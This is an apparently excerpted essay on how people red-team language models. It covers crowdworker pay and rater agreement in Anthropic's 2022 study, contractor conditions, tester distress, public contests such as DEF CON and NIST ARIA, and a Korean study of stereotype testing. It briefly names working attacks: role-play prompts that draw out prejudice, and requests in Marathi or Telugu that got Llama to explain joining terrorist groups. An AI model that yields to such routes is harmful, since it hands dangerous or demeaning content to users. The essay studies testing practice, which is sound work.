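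Gillespie and colleagues see companies shifting red-teaming towards data firms, often overseas. A contract worker who labels a polite, cheerful meal plan harmful may lose access to the next project if the person checking her work disagrees, while giving the expected answer would not carry that risk.

Smaller AI companies that can't afford a permanent red team can hire a specialist firm such as HiddenLayer or Mindgard. The client may give the firm much less access than an embedded assessor would have, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company on staff-like terms. A testing firm looks unnecessary if it finds nothing and may lose the client if it condemns the whole product, so it probably has an incentive to report a long list of fixable problems rather than conclude that the product shouldn't go on sale.

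### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest picture of red-teaming by contract workers, with details of who they were, their pay and their instructions. It describes an exercise that Anthropic ran on models that are long obsolete. The red team consisted of 324 people in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

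Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between \$7.50 and \$9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least \$15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork freelancers earned \$20 an hour.

Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in a survey about themselves. Of these, 60 were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. Each person seems to have chosen a single category, so some Hispanic workers may have counted themselves as white. None was under 25 and only two were over 64. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

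These figures may not accurately describe the people who produced most of the data. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody knows how many of them answered it. The anonymity also prevented the researchers from checking whether workers' backgrounds affected what they tried or how well it worked.

Ganguli and colleagues told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Workers had to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before they started. They didn't know which of several models they were talking to.

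After each message, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, which usually lasted no more than four turns, they rated how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The person who planned and carried out the attack therefore also judged the results. On average, workers reported success about 35% of the time.

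Anthropic also used the workers' choices from attacks on one large model to train scoring software that predicted which of two replies a worker would find less harmful. It then used this software to make other models safer, either by discarding the worst of several draft replies or by training a model to score well. If prolific workers supplied as large a share of that data as of the whole dataset, a few dozen people's sense of harm strongly influenced how these models behaved.

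Paying workers per set also rewarded speed. Some workers repeated one simple request for an insult, changing the target and the initial letter, which let them complete many attacks with little thought about whether any was useful. Others asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. A worker who knew no chemistry might well give a useless recipe the top score.

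### What happened when other people marked the attacks

Ganguli and colleagues suspected that a worker's rating of her own attack might depend on who she was and what she had tried. They drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half from each of two models, and had three other people rate every one on the same scale. All the reviewers came from Upwork. To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss's kappa:

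$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters gave the same score, and $P_e$ is how often they would have done so by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

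The researchers describe the reviewers' kappa of 0.55 as poor to fair agreement. As a rough guide, suppose the reviewers called 35% of attacks successful, the overall rate the attackers reported. Two reviewers would then agree by chance about whether the attack had worked in about 55% of conversations, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean they actually agreed in about 80%.

Agreement rose a little when the researchers left out the attackers' own ratings. Attackers may have rated themselves generously, or they may have been strict because they knew exactly what they had been trying to get. Kappa doesn't show which raters scored higher, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The question was also ambiguous. A reviewer who reads that an attacker wanted an insult and got a feeble one might rate how well the attempt succeeded or how bad the words were.

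One of the main findings depended on whether the workers or the scoring software judged the attacks. The workers' ratings showed no clear relation between a model's size and how easy it was to attack. The software's scores indicated that models trained with human feedback became much harder to attack as they grew, but this was to be expected because Anthropic had trained those models to score well on the same software. The workers' ratings were the more independent measure, although they were noisy and the workers had a personal interest in them.

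### Contract work since then

More recent evidence on pay and conditions is mostly about data workers in general, who label, rate and write material for AI companies. Some of them may also red-team, but their ordinary work doesn't involve attacking a model.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 such workers in the United States and interviews with 15, conducted by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was \$15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or \$22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. A quarter relied on public assistance. The union has an interest in organising these workers, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is stronger evidence that these conditions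 exist than of how common they are.

The survey results on training and time bear most directly on judgement. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. When tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half the workers felt it was often too short for accurate work. A rater without time to add up the calories in the wedding meal plan would have to judge the reply by its friendly tone and its closing line about a doctor, which both make it seem harmless.

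In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published three reports on contractors at OpenAI and Microsoft, based on leaked documents and anonymous workers. None of the reports concerns red-teaming, but they show how AI companies organise human judgement on a large scale. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), revealed that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal information. They rated and criticised the replies, checking for excessive flattery among other things. According to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

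Two of the workers in that second report worked for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor says it hires people for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI to do the work. Other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion, and one document tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person concerned. Workers told Cox that dismissals for AI use were common. If people who label red-team outputs also use AI this way, some apparently human verdicts may come from a language model, and the client may not know which.

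Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted either choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. One person's confession says nothing about how widespread this is, but even a modest amount of random labelling would distort an attack success rate. Suppose that 10% of outputs are harmful, that careful raters always get them right, and that one rater in ten flips a coin. The reported rate would be

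$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 14\%.$$

The coin-flippers would account for almost a third or more of the apparent harm, depending on how many real cases they caught. Sending each output to several raters would reduce the error but cost more, and low cost is one reason to use contractors.

The third report, *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), is the most relevant to harm. At least hundreds of contractors review users' requests to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, including photographs uploaded for editing. Many of the requests are sexual and involve pictures of real women. Contractors on an internal message board also described material promoting anorexia, and one wrote, "I recoiled." *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* (Endicott, 2026) adds that such material arrived without warning.

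Microsoft hired these contractors to judge quality by comparing edited images and choosing the better one. Their instructions are to trust their intuition and "when in doubt go with your first impression". Flagging offensive content is not part of the job. The person who recoiled had recognised a harm closely related to the one in the wedding meal plan, but her task was to decide how well the picture matched the request. A red team that asked her a different question might have recorded a serious finding.

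### Playing the adversary

Red-teaming involves work that rating does not. Gillespie and colleagues divide this work into three parts. The tester adopts the character of someone such as a harasser or a trafficker, invents a plan for that character, and then evaluates what the model produces. The character can also be a vulnerable user. To test the wedding meal plan, a tester would imagine wanting to starve herself, work out how to ask the chatbot for help without setting off its safeguards, and then drop the character to decide whether the reply could hurt someone.

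Pendse and colleagues call this cycle "interactional labor". It also includes writing up the result and starting again. They argue that taking part in something distressing affects people differently from watching it. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers report depression and intrusive thoughts.

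Red-teamers hurt nobody, so their work is closer to a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment than to the original. In Milgram's 1963 study, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. In the virtual version, participants knew the learner was a computer character, yet they still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when they could only exchange text with her, which is how most people red-team a chatbot. The experiment makes it plausible that pretending to do harm is stressful, but a single laboratory session can't show what months of it would do.

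Two red-teamers wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the motto of a red team would be "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and poor sleep, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. A tester in that position might stop an attack early out of reluctance, and a developer who saw only the results could wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack.

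The workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise seemed much happier. They said they enjoyed the tasks, and one called them "so fun". The well-being scores that Ganguli and colleagues report come from the reviewers, who read other people's attacks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers averaged 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. But these averages are based on 49 responses from 15 people. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it through the chat channel they shared with the workers. They planned to send it after every ten tasks, so anyone who hated the work could have left before receiving it.

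Ganguli and colleagues treated reviewing as potentially riskier than attacking, because reviewers read harmful conversations they didn't help write. Pendse and colleagues see a particular danger in taking part in those conversations. Both could be right, since attackers feel responsible for the harmful content and reviewers can't predict it. A company that wanted to know which job needed more protection could randomly assign willing workers to attack or review, then ask them all the same questions. It would probably have to study crowdworkers who choose their own topics separately from employees who are assigned them.

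### Protections from other professions

People in several older professions also have to imagine, witness or record terrible things. Pendse and colleagues looked at how four of these groups protect themselves and suggested what red teams could copy.

| Profession | Shared difficulty | What red teams could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A role can linger after the performance | A routine for leaving the role, talks about how it felt, and separate user profiles or chat programs for attacks |
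| Therapists | The supply of suffering seems endless | Varied assignments, and a sense of contributing to a larger effort |
| Conflict photographers | They must look closely at horrors to document them | Treating exposure like a dose of radiation, learning one's own warning signs, and rituals before and after work |
| Content moderators | The same kinds of material keep coming | Smaller images, no sound, paid peer supporters, and news of what their work achieved |

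These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they work for red-teamers, though there is some evidence for moderators. One study found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those with access to mental health services, but no significant reduction among those who used the services. The most distressed people may also be the most likely to see a counsellor, which could hide a real benefit. Moderators have also told researchers that they avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them or suspected that their employer would hear about it.

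Contract workers may not be able to get psychological help. Only 23% of respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey had health insurance through their employer. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator without adequate insurance who asked permanent staff to help her pay for a psychiatric appointment. They propose a professional body for red-teamers, modelled on the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which could negotiate health cover and paid time to recover after a session. They also suggest that non-disclosure agreements may cover the weaknesses testers find but not how the work made them feel, so testers from different companies might be able to support one another, though each would need to check her own contract first.

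In 2022, to protect workers, Anthropic warned them what they might see, encouraged breaks, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. It paid reviewers by the hour because quotas add stress. Attackers could choose any topic within their own tolerance for risk.

Letting testers avoid topics that upset them affects what a test finds. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in the reviewed sample. Workers may have avoided them because they were upsetting, or may simply have thought of insults first. A developer who gives testers this freedom therefore can't treat a small number of findings about child abuse as evidence that the model is safe on that subject. The developer would need other people to test the most distressing subjects, ideally specialists who had agreed to the work and had support while doing it.

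Organisers can also overestimate how well their protections work. Nobody used the on-call therapists at the DEF CON event, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it. They also point out that monitoring workers' well-being could become another form of surveillance, and that bad results could increase an employer's legal liability. Employers therefore have some reason not to collect the data that would show whether their protections work.

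### Does exposure change the verdict?

There is very little evidence on whether exposure to harmful content changes red-teamers' judgement. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. A Korean study has since measured distress among red-teamers from stigmatised universities, but distress does not show that their judgement changed. Researchers would have to follow the same raters over time to show that exposure alters ratings, and no such study of red-teamers seems to exist.

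Several researchers have found that content moderators become emotionally desensitised, apparently as a way of coping, which gives some reason to suspect that repeated exposure also affects red-teamers' judgements. A desensitised moderator can still apply a detailed rulebook, so the labels may not change. Desensitisation should matter most where the instructions rely on a personal reaction, as Anthropic's did when they left harm undefined. Microsoft's advice to go with a first impression, though it concerns image quality, has the same weakness, because repeated exposure may change that impression.

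Some moderators have also come to share the fringe views they read every day, according to work that Pendse and colleagues cite. For someone who rates misinformation, this could be worse than numbness, since they might stop seeing a conspiracy theory as false. Experience can also improve judgement, because someone who has read thousands of hateful messages will recognise coded insults that a newcomer would miss. Whether a veteran judges better or worse than a beginner may well depend on the type of harm.

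If the raters most sensitive to a harm quit, the verdict could also change even though no one has changed her mind. For example, a company might have 100 raters, of whom 40 consider the wedding meal plan harmful. If half of those 40 find the work unbearable and quit, along with a tenth of the other 60, then 20 of the remaining 74 raters (27%) would consider it harmful. If the company draws three raters at random and uses the majority's judgement, the chance of a "harmful" label falls from about 35% to 18%.

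The numbers are invented, and departures could have the opposite effect if numbed or bored workers left first. None of the sources on contractors or red-teamers measures who leaves and how they had been rating. A company could find out fairly cheaply by mixing the same few dozen outputs into every rater's work each month. It could then check whether individuals' labels changed over time, and whether those who left had labelled the outputs differently from those who stayed.

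## Red-teaming by the public and by the groups at risk

A company that picks its own red-teamers influences what they notice and what they call harmful. People who want to open red-teaming to outsiders give two reasons, which need different kinds of evidence.

One reason for involving the public is that outsiders find harms that staff miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written partly by organisers of public exercises, describes common criticisms that in-house teams may lack diversity, know too much about the system, and prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would suggest. One way to test whether outsiders find different harms would be to give them and staff the same model for the same length of time, then count the harms that only one group found.

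The other reason is that people who bear a harm should have a say in defining it. An industry practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Emily argued that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". The number of failures that testers find can't settle whether she is right. Suppose that people who had recovered from anorexia tested the chatbot that wrote the wedding meal plan and found nothing that staff had missed. They might still deserve a say in how little food is too little, because they live with the consequences. Thousands of members of the public could also find hundreds of new failures without influencing what the company counts as a failure. The power to add a category of harm, overrule a verdict or delay a release would be evidence that people had a say.

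### The DEF CON contest of 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 drew 2,244 people, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a press release from the organisers. The organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that later ran several similar events. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Some participants were not professional hackers. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and Michigan Public (2023) reported on a community college student who had come to the conference just for this contest. The White House supported the event, and Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind.

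The organisers set the rules. Participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, so anyone who tried them all had less than two and a half minutes for each. Winners received a graphics card. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the subjects included political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and chatbots' claims to be sentient.

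Singh and colleagues compare the scoring to a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition in which players earn points by meeting conditions that the organisers set. A participant who thought a reply harmful for a reason outside the 21 categories therefore had little incentive to pursue it. Paras, a practitioner they interviewed, liked working from a list because testers then know what to look for. But he noticed that even when organisers invite testers to go beyond a list, "they often lean back on that list".

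The contest mainly produced data. Participants sent and received about 165,000 messages, roughly 74 each, and the organisers published a dataset of conversations that elicited harmful content. In 2024 Humane Intelligence used the dataset to set up a bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers also shared results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. It is much less clear what any of the eight developers changed.

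When the organisers' report on the results came out in 2024, ITPro Today observed that anecdotes about misbehaving chatbots rarely show how common a problem is, or whether the software is working as intended. The organisers didn't claim in the report to settle either question. The contest also couldn't show that the crowd had found harms the companies had missed, because that would require company staff to attempt the same tasks in the same time.

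The 2024 DEF CON contest was more procedural and was meant to simulate a realistic evaluation, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Judges assessed every submission by hand, but what counted as harm was still subjective.

### Spoilers, recipes and road trips

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest as part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The wider pilot also included fixed prompts and testing by ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, according to its official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

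NIST wrote the scenarios and defined what counted as failure. Red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore someone's dietary needs, and a travel planner state falsehoods, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. In the instructions, reprinted in NIST (2025), spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information, and the meal planner stands in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. These substitutes spare testers from distressing material and should make failures easier to recognise. But they also leave the public with little to contribute about harm, because recognising a spoiler doesn't require personal experience of harms such as discrimination.

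Kennedy and colleagues describe the meal-planning task as drawing out harmful advice about food. NIST's instructions gave testers a narrower goal, to make the application violate a user's stated restrictions or preferences. The wedding meal plan would probably have passed, because it gave the user what she asked for. An application could also fail by withholding food-related content the user had requested, so a chatbot that refused to write the plan might have failed.

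Seven NIST-trained annotators labelled 508 conversations from all parts of the pilot, and four of them assessed risk. These four made 741 initial judgements about whether an application had broken a rule. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%), even though NIST had written the rules for these scenarios itself. A smaller set of labels, which NIST calls calibrated, contains 49 violations and 218 non-violations. The proportion of violations is lower in this set, but calibration may not be the cause because the two sets differ in size.

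The red-teamers also had some influence on the results, because they reported how many of their attacks had worked, how obvious the failures were, and whether they had produced any harm outside the scenario. NIST then combined labels and questionnaires into example risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
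| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. But the scores do show how much the red-teamers' opinions counted. Each overall score is the highest of three component scores, and the red-teaming score determined the result only for the travel planner. Each red-teaming score is the average of one score from the annotators' labels and one from the red-teamers' answers, which were 3.52 and 2.24 for the travel planner.

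The red-teamers' half of the score depended only on how many attacks they thought had succeeded and how relevant the application's output seemed to them. Their answers about harms outside the scenario did not affect the score, although that question was the most likely to reveal something NIST had not anticipated. The published scores identify the applications only by letter, so readers can't check whether a developer fixed anything.

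### CAMLIS and Singapore

Later that October, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, says the testers were about 40 AI researchers. On either account, the testers were a skilled group rather than a cross-section of the public.

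Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a Synthesia program that generates video avatars. Testers used six risk categories from a NIST framework, and the organisers also asked them to assess how useful the framework was. The testers could therefore question the definitions of harm as well as apply them, and they reportedly found some categories too vague to use.

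The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A team that spoke only English might well have missed this, which gives some support to the idea that more varied teams find more problems. Neither account explains who decided that a method was new or that its result was harmful. Company representatives attended and could have learned about the problems directly, but neither account describes any fixes.

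The government never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. An invited red-teamer confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post apparently about the same exercise, that the report never appeared, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions" from the date, January 2025. The claim that the report was never published is well supported, but the claim of a political motive depends on anonymous sources.

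Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024 on a challenge covering nine countries and their languages. Participants met in person and online to look for biases specific to their cultures, using a method that the partner institutes had developed. Kennedy and colleagues say that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks, and that Singapore's government is pursuing the areas that need more work. They don't say how many people took part, who judged the submissions or which biases they found. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one works for the Singaporean authority, so they have an interest in presenting the exercise as a success. The design is still promising, because testers may miss a prejudice that is obvious to people in another country.

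### Twenty people test for a prejudice against themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the study of prejudice against *jibangdae*, recruited 20 people who had attended these regional universities and experienced the prejudice. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and elsewhere, advertised on two Korean online forums, asked applicants about their experiences, and excluded seven who showed possible symptoms of trauma. After a short training session, each participant had up to 45 minutes to try to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express the stereotype. The whole session lasted two to two and a half hours, and each participant received \$38.

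Participants scored their own attempts on a four-point scale for how clearly the chatbot had broken the rule, and could also mark a case as ambiguous. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 failed. The success rate is 63%, or 80% if the ambiguous cases are included. Other raters might have produced quite different figures, especially because some research has found that people from a targeted group rate the same conversation as more harmful than others do.

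Participants tended to see a reply as more harmful if it sounded like a real person or failed to challenge a biased remark. Many also objected when a chatbot treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised its victims to overcome it by themselves. One reply explained that universities in Seoul often admit the students with the highest exam scores, which leads to a stereotype that regional students are less intelligent. The study lists this reply as harmful because it presents inequality as a given without criticising it, though an outsider might read it as an accurate account of the prejudice.

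Participants still found some replies hard to judge, despite their personal experience. Some forced themselves to label a reply safe because it cited facts or statistics, even though the reply hurt them, and one felt "overpowered by logic". Others couldn't decide whether to blame the chatbot when their own prompt had supplied the prejudice. The most common approach, which 17 of the 20 participants used, was to ask the chatbot to play a prejudiced character.

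To measure the effects on participants, the researchers compared questionnaires from before and after the task. They reported most changes as effect sizes, calculated as

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}.$$

Distress, which participants rated from 0 to 100, rose on average by slightly more than the change typically varied between people ($d \approx 1.1$). Negative emotions rose by a similar amount ($d \approx 1.0$), and awareness of stigma also increased ($d \approx 0.7$). Collective self-esteem, which concerns how people value their group and think others value it, fell ($d = 0.47$). This fall was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$) and would not remain significant after a standard correction for the number of scales tested. Individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

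The researchers recommended further support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions. One participant found the replies hard to dismiss because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," and another was angry at having succeeded too well.

Yet most participants said they would gladly do it again, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. In interviews they described a new sense of agency. They had relied on chatbots without much question, but now saw themselves as able to expose the software's faults and protect others. One hoped that the work would nudge AI's "moral perspective, even just a bit". The evidence of agency is weaker than the evidence of distress, because the researchers did not measure agency on a scale. They had also presented red-teaming to the participants as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged such answers.

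The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of seeing one's own group insulted from the effect of reading abuse in general or of doing 45 minutes of demanding work. It also didn't follow participants over time, so how long the distress lasted is unknown.

A comparison group could also have tested whether outsiders would have missed these harms. Participants thought they would, and some of their scenarios clearly drew on personal knowledge. For example, a private tutor who had heard that parents in one area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities asked a chatbot to imagine how such a parent might talk after an interview. This is a good way to find realistic test cases, but graduates of Seoul universities may have heard similar remarks. The researchers could have given some of these graduates the same task, then asked people from both groups to rate all the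 replies without knowing whose prompts had produced them.

The participants decided what counted as harmful within the study, which is more than the organisers of DEF CON or ARIA allowed. They felt a sense of agency, but they had no authority over the chatbots, and the paper describes no arrangement for the developers to act on their decisions.

### Labour without power

Zuri, a community college student who took part in the DEF CON contest, told Singh and colleagues that such events could change the balance of power and make AI development fairer. She also worried that companies appeared to be listening to communities when they were "just harvesting data".

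Singh and colleagues similarly object that organisers usually invite the public to test a system after a company has built it, when it is too late to influence what the company builds or why. Participants type prompts and label the replies, producing a dataset for developers, but the company keeps the power to decide what the labels mean. The researchers compare this process to reporting a post on social media, where a user has to reduce a complicated complaint to a category such as "harassment".

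People who test for harms to their own group draw on painful memories. The KAIST researchers acknowledge that such work could appropriate a community's knowledge without protecting or recognising the people who supply it, and they ask who benefits from including them. They argue for paying these testers as experts and designing the work to give them a voice. Better pay would address part of this concern, but testers may still have no say in how their findings are used.

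Defenders of public exercises reply that participants benefit too. Amari, another student at DEF CON, valued learning from the people there and wanted more of the Black community to know about such events. Gavin, a security practitioner, thought that people who had made a chatbot say whatever they wanted would learn not to trust it. These benefits are good reasons to attend and weaken the charge of exploitation, but learning how a model fails doesn't give participants a say in the next model.

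Public feedback on one version of a model may help to train the next, since, as many developers would say, models are always under development. But participants can't tell whether it did unless the developer reports which feedback it used. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a public body should be a partner in the exercise, so that society keeps control of the agenda. They add that such exercises can help smaller companies that struggle to test their own products. The CAMLIS exercise shows the weakness of relying on a public body, since the government partner could keep the results from the public and even from most of those who might have acted on them. Singapore's government seems to have made more use of its exercise, although the evidence comes from the organisers.

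Samantha, an expert on AI risk who helped to organise a public event, questioned whether most people want power over these systems. She thought the public didn't need to be involved in the details of design, because "they just want to be protected." Taking part does require time and effort, and someone with an eating disorder shouldn't have to attack a chatbot to be safe from it. But somebody still has to decide what people need protection from. Her argument is a good reason not to expect everyone to take part, but a much weaker reason to leave that decision to a company's staff.

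Affected people disagree with one another, so giving them more power would not settle every dispute. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. A hidden instruction had added diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not show only white men. Some people argued afterwards that models shouldn't reproduce historical bias, while others objected to erasing it. A panel drawn from the public might have been just as divided, and the organisers would have needed a fair way to reach a decision.

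### What public-interest testing would require

Singh and colleagues want public red-teamers to be able to question how a company works and where people will use its product, as well as examine the model's replies. This implies involving them before the system is finished. As an example of what outsiders can achieve, the researchers mention the US activists without scientific training who influenced which government-funded AIDS research took place. The contestants at DEF CON, by contrast, only worked through a list of tasks.

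They also say that organisers must be accountable for how they respond to findings, and must build trust and reciprocity with participants. Participants also need preparation. Whistledown took part in an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, that combined red-teaming with practical uses of AI in Black communities. Most people at the event were beginners, and Whistledown compared putting them straight into the exercise to giving "caviar to a baby". People who don't yet understand a system can still say what harms them, but they may struggle to find out when the system would cause that harm.

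Some organisers have already had people outside AI companies judge outputs. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials worked with researchers, journalists and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions about elections for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. This arrangement suits a subject where local knowledge matters, because an election official knows which mistake about a polling place could keep someone from voting. But the officials were still experts, and voters who might receive the wrong answer could have different priorities.

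Singh and colleagues propose a "reasonable expectation of safety", modelled on the reasonable expectation of privacy. It begins with people's experiences of harm from AI and involves two questions. Did the person show that they expected to be safe, for instance by using the system within its rules? Would the public recognise that expectation as reasonable?

Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, relying on an Air Canada chatbot's statement that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused his claim and argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable, noting that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The decision depended on what a customer could reasonably expect, not on whether a red-teamer would have thought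 the chatbot's answer harmful.

The same questions would change how someone judged the wedding meal plan. A rater would ask whether the user had followed the chatbot's rules, which she had, and whether someone asking for diet help can reasonably expect an answer that won't endanger her health. Most people would probably agree that she can, but they might disagree about whether the closing advice to see a doctor was enough. Singh and colleagues argue that companies and experts can't settle such questions alone. The discussion would need to include people who have had eating disorders and people who simply want to lose weight and would resent a refusal.

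## How people rate an output and what happens when they disagree

Organisers usually show a red-teaming output to one or more raters, who label it harmful or safe, or score it on a scale. If two raters disagree about the wedding meal plan, the organisers have to work out why and decide which label to record. These decisions can greatly change a test's result. In one recent study, the same raters' labels give a harm rate of 13% if both raters have to call a reply harmful, and 40% if one is enough.

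### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. When most outputs are harmless, this can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters label the same 100 outputs:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 |

The raters agreed on 90 outputs, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them called harmful.

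Cohen's kappa, $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, corrects for chance in the same way as the statistic that Ganguli and colleagues used, but for two raters. The observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.90 here. To find the chance agreement $P_e$, imagine that each rater handed out labels at random but still called 10% of outputs harmful. Both would say "harmful" for 1% of outputs ($0.1 \times 0.1$) and "safe" for 81% ($0.9 \times 0.9$), so $P_e = 0.82$. Then

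$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Kappa depends on both how often raters disagree and how common harm is. If the two raters had agreed on 45 harmful and 45 safe outputs and still split on ten, five each way, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters were confused or simply that few outputs were harmful.

Researchers who have many raters, missing ratings or a scale with several points often use Krippendorff's alpha instead:

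$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha's values have the same meaning as kappa's. On an ordered scale, alpha can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2.

### Why some studies find much more agreement than others

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) found unusually high agreement among raters. They work at Appen, a company that sells human ratings and other data to AI developers. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them with images, and sent each prompt to four models. Seventeen trained raters scored the 2,904 replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 overall, but only 0.53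 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of harms to disabled people, found much lower agreement. The researchers developed twelve categories of harm with more than 100 people with disabilities. The categories include dangerous advice, pity, and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters. The researchers put 175 prompts to three models, and two raters from a group of four people with personal experience of disability labelled each of the 525 replies harmful or safe. The two raters agreed on 382 replies (73%), but the mean kappa was 0.31.

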